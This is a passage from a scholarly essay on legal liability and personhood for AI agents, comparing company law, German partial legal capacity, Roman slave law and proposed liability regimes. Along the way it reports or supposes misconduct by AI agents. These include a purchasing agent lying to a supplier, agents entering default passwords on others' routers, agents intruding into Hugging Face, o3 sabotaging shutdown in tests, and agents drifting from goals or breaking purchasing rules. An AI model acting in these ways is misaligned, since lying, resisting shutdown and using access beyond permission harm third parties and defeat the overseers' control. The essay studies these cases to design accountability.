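Teubner's account describes legal personality more accurately. Bilta was a vehicle for two fraudulent directors and probably had no judgement separate from theirs, but it was a legal person and could sue them. A company can be registered without showing that it is capable of moral reasoning. List's account better explains why it makes sense to blame the ferry company, which could have recognised that its procedures were dangerous and changed them. Attribution may therefore be enough to decide who pays, but blame requires something more like List's conditions.

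### Extending the account to AI

List describes a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If such a system can be responsible, then in principle an electronic one could be too. List did not claim in 2021 that any AI system met the conditions for responsibility.

Today's language models can discuss the ethics of lying, which partly meets the first condition. But List also requires that moral judgements affect what the system does. The purchasing agent might condemn lying when asked and still lie to get a better price. People and companies do this too, and we blame them because they could have acted on their judgement. To blame the agent on the same grounds, we would need to know whether its condemnation could have influenced its choice or was only a suitable answer to a question.

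List's practical proposal does not depend on settling this. Under it, regulators would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system was fit to bear responsibility or a legal representative took full responsibility for it. Either arrangement would need to be backed by assets or insurance. Where neither arrangement is realistic, List suggests strict liability for owners or operators.

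*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply in the same journal, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, since the technical challenges are considerable and a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability fills a responsibility gap only if there is an independent case for holding the group that accepts the liability responsible. Champagne and Tonkens's blank-check proposal has the same problem.

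List would give AI systems legal rights only if doing so served human beings and perhaps other living creatures. Similarly, a university may own buildings and hire staff because this helps it educate people, not because the university matters in itself. List suspects that legal rights for AI systems would not serve this purpose while the systems have only limited autonomy, but might as they become more capable.

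### Chesterman's objection

Chesterman argues that the analogy fails because companies are made up of people. A company's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose behaviour even its makers may not understand. Making AI systems legal persons could also help people avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, for example, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the damage it caused.

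One reply is that companies also make decisions that no individual made. Suppose a ferry company will open a new route only if there is enough demand, a crew is available and the harbour is safe. Its three directors vote on each condition separately, and the company's rules determine the outcome from these votes.

| | Enough demand? | Crew available? | Harbour safe? | Open the route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
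| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes |

The company opens the route even though every director thinks it should not. If it instead followed the majority on all four questions, it would contradict itself by accepting all three conditions for opening the route but refusing to open it. List cites formal results showing that a group cannot always adopt the majority's view on each question and remain consistent, and that it may end up with a view that none of its members holds.

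This refutes the idea that every decision of a company is really some person's decision, but it does not fully answer Chesterman. The result depends only on the three directors' votes and a rule that anyone can read. An investigator can ask Director A why the harbour seemed unsafe, and ask all three why they kept a voting rule that could override their unanimous opinion. Nobody can question the parts of a neural network this way.

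List acknowledges that people constitute a company, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist and influence how it behaves. For List, this makes an AI system's actions even more clearly its own. But it also makes those actions harder to explain, because the system has no members who can give evidence. List recommends that AI systems carry a recorder like an aircraft's. This would help investigators reconstruct a decision, but they could not press a record for reasons as they could a witness.

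Chesterman's objection has less force against Teubner's hybrids, which Beckers and Teubner treat as collective actors in *Responsibility for algorithmic misconduct*. Like companies, these hybrids include people, so a purchasing department that uses an AI agent still has staff who can answer questions.

### Why companies respond to sanctions

A company feels nothing when a court fines it. The fine works because it reduces the company's value to its owners, who can replace the managers, and because managers care about their jobs and reputations. A regulator can also threaten to withdraw the company's licence to operate.

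The law can reach some of these people directly. List assigns responsibility to those who knowingly carry out a company's wrongful act, those who authorise it and those who design the organisation badly. Directors also owe duties to the company, which is why Bilta's liquidators could sue its directors. Hansmann and Kraakman consider criminal penalties and public shaming poor substitutes for assets in making a firm keep its promises, especially when it has many owners who change constantly. Chesterman notes that courts can also "pierce" the corporate veil and look behind the company to its owners when someone has used the company for fraud or injustice.

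An AI agent with legal personality would have no officers of its own to punish. It could have assets only if someone supplied them or let it keep its earnings, and Chesterman calls a machine's liability "an empty formality" if it owns nothing. Its developer and operator might also give it autonomy and then disclaim control over it.

List answers that legal personality would no more excuse developers and operators than it excuses company directors. Directors can still be held liable because company law gives them duties that courts enforce. For the same to be true of developers and operators, a statute that made AI agents legal persons would have to impose comparable duties on them and let courts reach their assets when they abused the arrangement.

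Chesterman accepts that people could set up corporate structures for AI systems, provided any limit on liability is transparent and follows the ordinary rules for companies. The manufacturer could already put its purchasing agent in a subsidiary with little money. The supplier would then face the same obstacles in suing the subsidiary, and might collect little even if it won. The supplier needs a rule that treats the agent's lie as the act of someone who can pay, possibly the manufacturer.

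## Limited legal status and three liability regimes

Teubner proposes a rule that would give the purchasing agent just enough legal status to commit a wrong and would make the manufacturer pay for it. German lawyers call this kind of status *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, and applied the term to people and associations long before anyone applied it to software.

### Partial legal capacity in German law

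An unborn child in Germany can inherit, and civil law protects it against injury in the womb, although full legal capacity begins only at birth. Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, treats this as one of many stages between no legal capacity and full legal capacity. Associations provide other examples. German partnerships and associations of flat owners in shared buildings already acted as single parties in practice before the Federal Court of Justice recognised their limited legal capacity, in 2001 for partnerships and in 2005 for flat owners' associations.

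According to *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022), jurists in the 1930s defined the concept as the status of a human being or association that has legal capacity only where a specific rule grants it. The concept then helped to strip German Jews of their rights. It survived the period through court decisions about the unborn and about companies not yet fully registered.

Mocanu explains that partial capacity starts from nothing and adds each capacity as the entity's function justifies it. Full personality starts with the whole set, and the lawmaker has to justify whatever it takes away. Starting with full personality is the only acceptable approach for human beings, as the 1930s showed, but starting with partial capacity is safer for software, because an agent that can sign contracts for a manufacturer does not then also acquire constitutional rights or the rights of a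 worker. A purchasing agent is not on its way to full status, as unborn children and unregistered companies are, so the closer precedent is the flat owners' association, whose limited status is permanent.

### Slaves who ran Roman businesses

Writers on AI often look further back, to Rome. SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008) describes how slaves there carried out most trade and commerce, working as shopkeepers, merchants, bankers and estate managers. But the law classed them as things. They could not own property, sue or be sued, so anyone who traded with a slave needed a claim against the master.

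Roman law developed several claims against masters for what their slaves did. If the master had put a slave in charge of a shop, suppliers could sue the master for the full price of what the slave bought for it. Many slaves instead traded with a *peculium*, a fund the master owned and the slave managed. The master was then normally liable only up to the value of the fund. If the slave owed a wine grower 1,000 sesterces and the fund held 600, the grower could recover only 600, rather than the full 1,000 he could have claimed for wine bought for the master's shop. If the slave stole or damaged something, the master could pay for it or hand the slave over to the victim.

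*Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) draws two lessons from this. The first is that several remedies existed side by side because masters and their trading partners had different interests. The second is that the Romans worked out the division of risk gradually. The paper does not offer Roman law as a blueprint, because slaves were human beings who thought and felt, and they could do far more on their own than AI systems could in 2023. The gap in ability has shrunk considerably since then, but the difference in thought and feeling remains.

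Roman law also casts some doubt on Teubner's claim that a helper needs some legal capacity before anyone else can be liable for its wrongs. Roman courts held masters liable for their slaves' agreements and thefts while still classing the slaves as things, so a legal system can evidently attribute a wrong to something without first classing it as a person.

### Personality as a bundle

Whether a Roman slave had any legal personality depends on how it is defined. The usual definition treats anything with a right or duty as a legal person. Kurki (2019) argues that this is too broad in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of *A Theory of Legal Personhood*. Suppose a legislature thinks that household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against cruelty to them. If the robots matter for their own sake, the Act gives them a right, but few people would call them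 legal persons, just as animal welfare laws don't make dogs legal persons. The robots would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them and if switching one off counted as attempted homicide.

Kurki therefore treats legal personality as a bundle of separable elements, including protection of one's life and body, ownership, the power to make contracts, and liability for one's own wrongs. No single element is necessary or sufficient. A baby has a passive form of personality, made up mostly of protections, while an adult also has the active form and can sign contracts and commit crimes. Only something that matters for its own sake can be a purely passive person, so Kurki denies that rivers and temple idols are legal persons, even if a legislature has declared that they are. An AI system that does not matter for its own sake could be a person only in the active sense, through the duties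 it can bear and the legal powers it can exercise. It could make a contract without understanding it, as long as the other party could rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing.

This gives a scale for placing the proposals, with a mere tool at one end. At the other end, Kurki imagines an AI system that trades shares with its own money, calculates that insider trading is worth the risk, and pays the fines and compensation itself when it is caught, while its designers owe nothing. An AI system that represents someone else falls in between.

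Mocanu objects that a bundle has no clear lower limit. If no single element is decisive, any minimum number of elements for personhood is arbitrary, so she prefers to speak of a gradient. Her objection matters for deciding what deserves to be called a "person", but it matters less to the supplier, who only needs the purchasing agent to have one element, the capacity to breach a duty.

### Why Teubner stops short of full personality

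In *Digital Personhood?*, an English summary of his 2018 article, Teubner argues for giving software agents a limited legal status "carefully calibrated to their specific role". For most agents, that role is to assist somebody else. An agent that concludes contracts for a manufacturer needs the power to bind the manufacturer but no property of its own. For the manufacturer to be liable even when nobody at the company did anything wrong, the agent must be capable of a breach of duty for which the company has to answer.

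Full legal personality would also let software own assets and pay damages from them. Beckers and Teubner think this would make sense only for software that acted in its own economic interest, which they consider a future possibility. They also think it would be useless in more complicated cases. When staff and software make a decision together, nobody can identify a single electronic person as responsible, and when hundreds of algorithms react to one another, there are too many candidates.

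Others consider even this limited status unnecessary. Wendehorst (2020), in *KI und Rechtsnormen der Haftbarkeit*, warns that treating machines like humans in even a few respects would encourage ethically dubious confusion. If a machine did need its own funds, she would rather create a new type of company for it, an "e-GmbH". She expects strict liability and compulsory insurance to achieve the desired results with much less strain.

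Teubner objects to strict liability because a court that applies it does not ask whether anyone acted wrongfully, and because the statutes tend to exclude purely financial losses, which are what software agents mostly cause. Both objections are to existing statutes. A legislature could write a new one that made operators pay for financial losses, but only when their agents behaved in a way that would be wrongful in a human. Such a statute would differ little from Teubner's own proposal, which he describes as a kind of strict liability.

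Auer agrees with him that AI does not yet need a special rule of strict liability, but for a different reason. She argued in 2019 that it was too uncertain how AI systems would cause harm, and that this uncertainty counted equally against creating a new legal status. Courts and regulators now have real chatbots, purchasing systems and intrusions to consider, so the argument from uncertainty is weaker against both reforms than it was.

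### Three risks and three regimes

Beckers and Teubner develop the idea of a legal status fitted to an algorithm's role into a full scheme of liability. Drawing on research on machine behaviour, they first distinguish between algorithms that act individually, together with humans, or collectively with other algorithms. Who should pay depends on both the technology and what people have come to expect of algorithms in a given setting, for instance that a trading program acts on behalf of a client.

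They propose three regimes because a single rule for all AI would ignore these differences, and with a separate rule for each industry, legislators would focus on whatever was politically prominent. People hit by automated cars might then get generous protection while hospital patients got none.

| Risk | What acts | Status of the algorithm | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: someone delegates a task to an algorithm | The algorithm | Partial legal capacity | The operator |
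| Association: people and algorithms decide together | The human-machine association | Member of a network | Usually the developer first, then the other members by share |
| Interconnection: many algorithms react to one another | No identifiable actor | Part of a risk pool | A fund that the industry finances |

A court would turn to the second regime only if the first did not apply, and to the fund only if neither regime applied.

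The Hong Kong investor Samathur Li entrusted money to a broker, Costa, who used a supercomputer called K1 as a robo-adviser. K1 predicted the prices of US stock futures from signs of investors' mood in online sources. It did very well in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading. On 14 February 2018 a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a set level, cost Li more than $20 million. Li sued Costa for $23 million. Beckers and Teubner believe that under existing law Li would get nothing if Costa had taken proper care.

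Their first regime, vicarious liability, has five conditions:

1. A person or organisation delegated a task to an algorithm.
2. The task required the algorithm to make autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acted wrongfully in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain.
4. Its action breached a duty of care in contract or tort.
5. The action caused the damage.

Only the operator is then liable as principal, although the victim can still bring a product liability claim against the developer. Compensation follows the ordinary rules of contract and tort and can include financial loss. Because Costa had delegated the management of Li's money to K1, Costa would have to pay for K1's breach. K1 would need only the capacity to perform, and therefore to breach, Costa's contractual duties. Beckers and Teubner think courts could recognise this capacity without new legislation, as German courts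 did for partnerships. That would be a bigger step than they suggest, because a partnership consists of people who can own things and answer for its debts.

In the Panama Papers investigation, an international group of journalists used software to mark, sort and select documents from an enormous leak about illegal tax practices. Beckers and Teubner add an invented mistake to this real case, in which the journalists accuse innocent people or companies. In their scenario, the software worked as intended and the journalists checked its selections diligently, so no single wrongful act explains the false accusation.

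The second regime, enterprise liability, applies where people and machines together produced an unlawful decision and their work was too closely intertwined to attribute it to either. The victim must prove that the joint decision caused the damage, but does not have to link the damage to any individual's action. The law attributes the decision to the association and makes its members pay according to how much each benefits from the association and controls it. Usually the victim would claim from the developer, as the hub of the network, and the developer would recover part of the money from the other members. In the newspaper case, Beckers and Teubner allow that the hub might be the news organisation instead. If it paid €100,000 and a court put the software company's share at 30 per cent, it could reclaim €30,000.

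Teubner suggested in 2018 that the law might recognise the association itself as the holder of rights and obligations. In their later scheme, Beckers and Teubner acknowledge that this would be completely new, and prefer instead to attribute the wrong to the association but make its members liable for compensation.

The newspaper example gives weak support for enterprise liability. A newspaper that prints a false accusation has chosen to publish it, and in English law it can be liable for defamation however the mistake arose. It may have a defence if it reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. When this defence succeeds, the law deliberately leaves the victim uncompensated to protect journalism, and enterprise liability would undo that choice whenever the journalists had used software. Lending decisions are a better example. Heine and Quintavalla describe a bank employee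 who refuses a couple a mortgage after a biased program has scored them as likely to default. Discrimination is hard to prove in this case because neither the employee's judgement nor the score alone determined the refusal.

In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices suddenly collapsed. The US Department of Justice eventually identified a trader, Navinder Sarao, whose program had allegedly placed false orders to mislead other trading algorithms, a practice called spoofing. Beckers and Teubner accept that spoofing triggered the crash, but they attribute most of the damage to similarly programmed high-frequency trading algorithms. Each algorithm may have worked correctly by itself, but they reinforced one another's reactions faster than any human could intervene.

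For such cases they propose a fund modelled on the American Superfund for cleaning up polluted land. It would pay if interconnected algorithmic decisions together caused damage and breached a legal duty. A regulator would run the fund and decide on claims. Firms would pay in advance according to their market share, which for trading algorithms might mean a small fee for access to the market. After a disaster, the regulator could also call on the firms best able to repair the damage, and order them to slow their algorithms down or, as a last resort, switch them off. A fund in one country cannot do much about worldwide networks. According to García-Micó's account of their book, they would prefer an international agreement but settle for a European fund that other countries might copy.

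The breach requirement is meant to stop investors from claiming for ordinary market losses. But it seems hard to meet in the case the fund is meant for, where every algorithm followed the rules and the harm came from their combination. A regulator would first have to write rules about the combined result, such as a limit on how fast trading programs together may move a price. Bora, who otherwise welcomes Teubner's approach, finds it misleading to speak of an "action" in this kind of network, because we attribute actions to actors and here there is none. The law can still assign responsibility, but it would be creating a party to claim against rather than discovering who acted.

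### What makes an algorithm's decision wrongful

Under the first regime, liability depends on whether the algorithm acted wrongfully. Beckers and Teubner call K1's stop-loss order unlawful without saying what K1 should have done. The size of the loss does not establish that the order was wrongful, because investors use stop-loss orders to limit their losses, and a careful human broker might have placed the same one.

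A court could ask what a competent human would have done. This standard works well for a lie about safety tests, but less well where people and machines make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 patients have tumours. Human radiologists would miss 50 of the tumours, while a diagnostic system misses 20, including five that any radiologist would have seen. By the human standard, the system was at fault in those five cases, even though patients are safer with it overall.

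Alternatively, a court could compare the system with others of its kind. The five patients might then lose because every system on the market has the same blind spot, and no hospital would have a reason to look for a better one. The comparison would also resemble asking whether the system was a defective product, a question that concerns its developer more than the hospital.

The human standard is the better minimum. It fits Teubner's argument from equal treatment, since a patient who would have won against a careless radiologist does not lose that claim when the hospital buys software. But it cannot be applied to tasks that no human could perform, such as K1's task of reading the whole internet for signs of investors' mood. The court would have to judge K1 by what Costa had promised Li, or by how similar systems performed.

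Some duties also require a judgement about competing interests. Teubner gives the examples of privacy, unfair competition and the German right to protection of one's business, where a court must weigh the interests on both sides to decide whether conduct was wrongful. A program may not have taken those interests into account at all. A court can still find fault if it applies an objective standard, but the judge will often be the first to weigh the interests, after the harm has occurred.

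The third condition limits the regime to conduct that a programmer can neither foresee nor explain, so a good explanation could defeat the claim. Suppose engineers examine the purchasing agent's records for six months and discover exactly why it lied. Read literally, the rule would no longer apply, and the supplier would be worse off for knowing the truth. An employer is liable for an employee's lie whether or not a psychologist can explain it. The condition makes more sense as a description of the type of system the regime covers, but dropping it would be better still.

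### Whether the operator should pay alone

Critics of the first regime think it unfair to put the whole burden on the operator, who did not build the agent. Some would make the developer the responsible principal instead, particularly if it keeps supplying updates. Beckers and Teubner reply that each party should bear the risk it has taken on. The developer is liable for the risks of programming and monitoring the agent under product liability law. The operator takes on the risk of delegation by handing a task to something that makes its own decisions, and gains from the division of labour.

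The comparison with employment supports them up to a point. If an engineer makes a careless mistake, the employer pays, and nobody sues the university that trained the engineer. But a developer can quickly change its agents, which a university cannot do with its graduates. One model may also work for thousands of operators. If it tends to lie under pressure, each operator pays for its own agent's lies, and none of them can retrain the model. The developer is best placed to prevent the harm but bears the cost only indirectly, through lost customers or contracts that let operators recover their losses from it. Product liability would make the developer directly liable for some harms, but as the supplier found, the European rules do not cover a company's lost orders.

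Operators also differ greatly. The manufacturer can buy insurance, choose between agents and restrict what they may send. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday is also a principal under the same five conditions, and could owe an unlimited sum if the agent defamed a hotel to get a refund. A sensible version of the rule would exempt private users or insure them automatically.

Teubner's argument from equal treatment is less straightforward in tort than in contract. The German contract rule on helpers makes no exception for careful firms, but in tort, section 831 of the German Civil Code lets an employer escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If software and employees were treated equally, a careful German operator should have the same defence, and the responsibility gap would reopen. The first regime contains no such defence, so it would treat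 victims of software better than victims of employees. English employers have no such defence either, so the argument from equal treatment is considerably stronger in England than in Germany.

Auer's doubt that liability can influence software also applies to the comparison with helpers. Someone who signs a contract without authority can be personally liable to the other side, and an employer who has had to pay may be able to recover the money from the employee. Neither threat can influence an algorithm that owns nothing. But the main reason for vicarious liability, that the employer gains from the work and can pay, still holds.

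### Telling the situations apart

The three regimes assign liability differently, so everyone involved has a reason to argue about which one applies. If the purchasing agent acted alone, the manufacturer owes the supplier €2 million. If the court finds that staff and software formed an association, the developer pays first. If the developer's share is then 60 per cent, the manufacturer's part falls to €800,000. The manufacturer would therefore stress how closely its buyers worked with the agent, and the developer would reply that the agent wrote the message by itself. A supplier who did not know which was true would have to sue both, and under the second regime would have to prove that nobody can separate the staff's contribution from the software's. The defendants hold the records needed to prove this.

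Even sympathetic readers classify the examples differently. Beckers and Teubner use Google's autocomplete function to illustrate the risks of digital assistants. García-Micó, in a 2023 review, praises their book for balancing compensation, innovation and prevention, but lists autocomplete as an example of interconnected algorithms. Heine and Quintavalla adopt the same three risks and describe a robot that can perform keyhole surgery by itself under a specialist's supervision. They class this as an association, but a court could just as well call it delegation because the robot performs the operation.

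The flash crash raises the same difficulty within the scheme. Beckers and Teubner say in a note that one of the other two regimes applies if a court identifies human involvement, and by their own account a human, Sarao, set off the crash. They would presumably answer that his part was too small to explain most of the damage. But the choice of regime would then depend on how much human involvement is enough, which the rules don't define.

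The categories also predate the way companies now use AI agents. A single operator may run many agents that divide up a task, check one another's work and create further agents as they go. No one could say which agent made a particular decision, so the case resembles interconnection, but it is obvious which company should pay. Several agents broke into Hugging Face, and all of them were OpenAI's. It would be strange for OpenAI's competitors to contribute to a fund for the damage just because OpenAI used more than one agent. The scheme would work better with a simpler test, in which each operator answers for all its own agents together and the fund covers only harm that arises between the agents of different operators.

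### What the scheme would add for the supplier

With that adjustment, the supplier case clearly belongs under the first regime. The manufacturer delegated the bargaining, the agent had to choose its own tactics, and the supplier lost its orders because of the lie. The rule can apply even when an agent exceeds its instructions, since García-Micó describes the autonomy risk as the risk that an algorithm will do so.

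The supplier still needs to show that the agent breached a duty, and partial legal capacity does not create one. Beckers and Teubner allow compensation for financial loss only where ordinary tort law does. The supplier's loss is purely economic, so a negligence claim in England would still fail. A claim for malicious falsehood could succeed only if the court inferred the agent's malice from its records. Once the law has an objective test of malice for that purpose, it hardly matters whether the agent is a partial legal person.

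The alternative is to treat the message as the manufacturer's own statement, as the Hamburg court did with Grok's post about Campact. Germany's highest civil court took a similar approach in its *Halzband* decision of 2009. A man's wife had used his eBay account to advertise a necklace as Cartier-style. Because he had not kept his password safe from her, the court treated him as if he had acted himself. It reasoned that people who trade online need to know who is behind an account. Gruber reads the decision as making the account legally part of its owner.

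*Halzband* depended on the husband's carelessness with his password, and German courts have since declined to extend it to contracts or to a shared Wi-Fi connection. Gruber doubts that it could apply to software agents, which are too independent to count as part of their users and are more like representatives. He also fears that judges would keep inventing new duties for users to find somebody in breach. The first regime avoids this because it does not require courts to find fault with a careful manufacturer. It also covers acts that involve no published statement a court could attribute to the operator, such as an agent deleting a customer's files or selling shares against instructions.

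For the lie, the simpler rule would serve the supplier just as well in defamation, with fewer conditions to prove. The scheme works better for the other harms, where a court has no statement to attribute. It helps there by making the operator liable for conduct that would be wrongful in an employee, but this liability does not require a new status for the agent, just as Roman law did not require one for slaves. The main argument for adding the status is that courts might adopt it without waiting for a legislature, in systems where vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who is a legal person. English law is one of these systems, but its courts have not done so.

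Under either rule, the supplier has to know whose agent sent the message. That is easy if the message carried the manufacturer's name, and may be very hard if it did not.

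## Telling AI agents apart and sanctioning them

If the message was unsigned, the supplier could ask the other buyers where it came from and learn only the name of an email account, and the agent that used the account might no longer exist. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law has to establish which AI agent did something before it can hold anyone accountable for it. A court that identifies a human liar knows whom to summon, because a person has one body and usually one name, but AI agents can copy themselves, pass work to one another and shut down within seconds.

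### The home network

In their example, set in 2030, a householder with slow internet accepts an offer of help from an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some test the connection, while others consult a service built on OpenAI's GPT-7. Small, cheap agents running on Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, examine the router and look for nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa, which manages the household's devices, coordinates with them all. Alexa then reports that the connection could be 60 per cent better, and the householder declines to look at the details.

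Three months later two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, because one or more AI agents entered default passwords. The householder asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents, which shut down months ago, had consulted a mapping service called MeshBoost. MeshBoost claims its AI only passes on what users provide. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, and nobody admits to running it.

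Even the number of agents that took part is unclear. Everything that worked on the householder's request could count as one agent, or the Claudes alone could count as eighteen.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems, one of which is establishing an AI agent's thin identity. An agent has thin identity if we can tie its acts to a human behind it. Banks solve a similar problem when they check their customers' identities so that investigators can trace a suspicious payment to a person.

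Several proposals would give AI agents thin identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with information for anyone who deals with it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would also assign every agent an accountable human owner. *AICID* (2026) proposes that a researcher register any AI system that writes scientific papers using an ORCID, the identifier that human authors already have. If the system fabricated data, readers could then find the person responsible. These schemes work only if agents have to show their identifiers, since anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to keep it anonymous.

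Thick identity is more demanding and requires that we can distinguish an agent from others as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because people cannot supervise everything their agents do. They imagine a legal system that can hold only Wal-Mart liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. The company may have had no warning, but the employee knew of the plan and could have prevented the murders by not committing them. Arbel and colleagues think the law should be able to sanction an AI agent itself, just as it should be able to sanction the employee.

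A sanction also has to reach the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins separately. But if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's wrongs, or transfer her money to Betty before a court can seize it, so the law has to sanction both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must draw the boundaries between AI agents according to the agents' goals.

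The comparison with the employee overlooks that a developer can retrain a model, while Wal-Mart cannot rewrite an employee's character. Sanctions are therefore not the only way to influence an AI agent. Arbel and colleagues reply that training does not reliably produce the goals a developer intends. They are right, but a sanction is no more certain to work on goals that nobody fully understands.

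### Why AI agents are hard to count

Copies of an agent may share a goal or compete, and agents built on different companies' models may cooperate so closely that they act as one. A long-running agent may receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains. If someone copies an agent and its memories, both copies have an equal claim to be the original. Nobody can settle which agents count as the same one by reading the goals off a model's weights, and behaviour can mislead because two instances may act alike for different reasons.

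Philosophers face a similar problem in deciding what a chatbot user is talking to. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates from David Chalmers, including the model itself, a particular piece of hardware running the model, and the model as it runs in a single conversation. But some systems switch models partway through a conversation, which would mean that the user had talked to two individuals. Chalmers therefore proposes the thread, which continues through the switch because the second model takes over the context from the first. The paper favors counting two individuals in such a conversation, one for each model.

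Deterrence depends on whether an agent cares only about the instance that is running or also about its copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies. The evidence is thin, because a more dramatic prompt might change a model's behaviour for other reasons. If the inference is right, shutting down one instance would be a weak sanction for such a model, because its copies would remain.

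### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues want to avoid these puzzles by creating a new legal person, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Humans would own it and AI systems would run it, but it would otherwise have a company's usual legal powers.

In the home-network story, the householder would first register an algorithmic corporation, and the register would record who owned it. The householder would then make the original Claude agent its manager and give it a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can spend the corporation's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue limited permissions, called tokens. One token might let a copy of Claude inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might let a second copy spend up to $100. The Qwen agents' tokens could let them look at nearby routers and take notes.

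Each legally effective act would need a digital certificate, which the other side could check against the public register in a fraction of a second. A bank that received a payment order from Claude would check only that the certificate was genuine and the payment within the permitted limit. It would not have to know whether this was the same Claude that had emailed it the day before. The signed records would also let investigators trace a transaction through the tokens to the corporation and its owner.

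The corporation could not avoid responsibility for a certified act by arguing that a junior agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the junior agent. The owner would have limited liability by default, with the usual exceptions, such as fraud.

The certificate works well for contracts and payments, because the other side can refuse to deal without one. It works less well for wrongs, because an agent can type a default password into a stranger's router or email a lie about safety tests without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate the corporation has, in law, "done nothing". Taken literally, this would give managers a reason to leave harmful acts uncertified. It would be better to require the certificate for transactions and let victims prove wrongs by any evidence, such as a record of who paid for the computing power.

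Partly for this reason, they doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot ask for credentials beforehand, and buyers of illegal goods prefer not to ask. They propose eventually requiring AI agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and requiring businesses to check that registration.

### How liability is supposed to work

The owner's name in the register provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself, because AI managers would have something to lose. The argument has five premises:

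1. AI agents sometimes cause harm that no person could have prevented at reasonable cost.
2. AI agents pursue goals, and need money and computing power to do so.
3. They can obtain these only through an algorithmic corporation.
4. Managers will therefore share control only with AI systems that have the same goals, and corporations whose managers choose badly will run out of money.
5. Having to pay damages makes a corporation's goals harder to achieve, so its managers will avoid causing harm.

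The first premise is true of some cases, including the supplier case as we have described it. It was probably not true of the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI had a monitoring system that it did not run on the test. Nobody knows which kind of case will be more common.

The second is almost true by definition, since an AI system cannot run without computing power. But an agent needs money tomorrow only if it will still have a goal tomorrow. A purchasing agent that runs for years might protect its budget, but losing next month's budget would not matter to an agent that exists for ten minutes to book a flight, unless it cared about its successors or its owner.

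The third premise is not yet true, because AI agents can already obtain computing power without any such corporation. It would become true only if governments required registration and sellers of computing power enforced that requirement. Even then, people could run freely available models on their own machines.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with two Claudes, one booking its user a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it would be foolish to give the second full control of the money. It might instead let the second research taxis to the airport, then extend its permissions if it proves reliable. Companies treat new employees similarly. If a manager misjudges another AI system, the two may race to spend the money on their own projects until the corporation collapses. The corporations that survive will be those that act as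 if they had a single set of goals. Arbel and colleagues call algorithmic corporations "markets for personal identity".

### Whether AI agents have stable goals

A manager can look for partners who share its goals only if its own goals are fairly settled. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether AI models' preferences are coherent. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. Models then had to choose between each version and thirty other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. If it would rather save ten trees than receive €100, for example, it should also rather save twenty.

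GPT-5.4 Mini met this standard in 74 per cent of comparisons when it reasoned before answering, and in 54 per cent when it did not. The larger GPT-5.4 did worse, at 59 per cent with reasoning and 41 per cent without. The test is strict, because one small reversal across the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, the results give little support to the idea that goals automatically become more coherent as models become more capable.

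A corporation's manager needs to stick to one goal over a long task, which is not quite the same as having preferences between hypothetical outcomes. An early study, *Technical Report* (2025), found that all the agents it tested tended to drift from their goals during long tasks under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), by contrast, newer agents running a fictional hedge fund mostly kept trying to maximise profits when something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. But when they received the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. This is a particular risk for an algorithmic corporation, whose managers would delegate work to cheaper models and then read the results.

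The argument is compatible with some of this, because it requires the corporation to be coherent, not every AI system inside it. Limited permissions would reduce the damage an unreliable subordinate system could do, and competition would remove badly run corporations. However, competition works slowly, and a corporation may harm many people before it fails. Competition also favours corporations that keep their money, so a corporation may do very well if the people it harms never discover who harmed them.

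### Whether losing money deters AI agents

The best evidence on the fifth premise comes from a setting close to the supplier case. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve AI models act as a company's purchasing agent. An environmental rule required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

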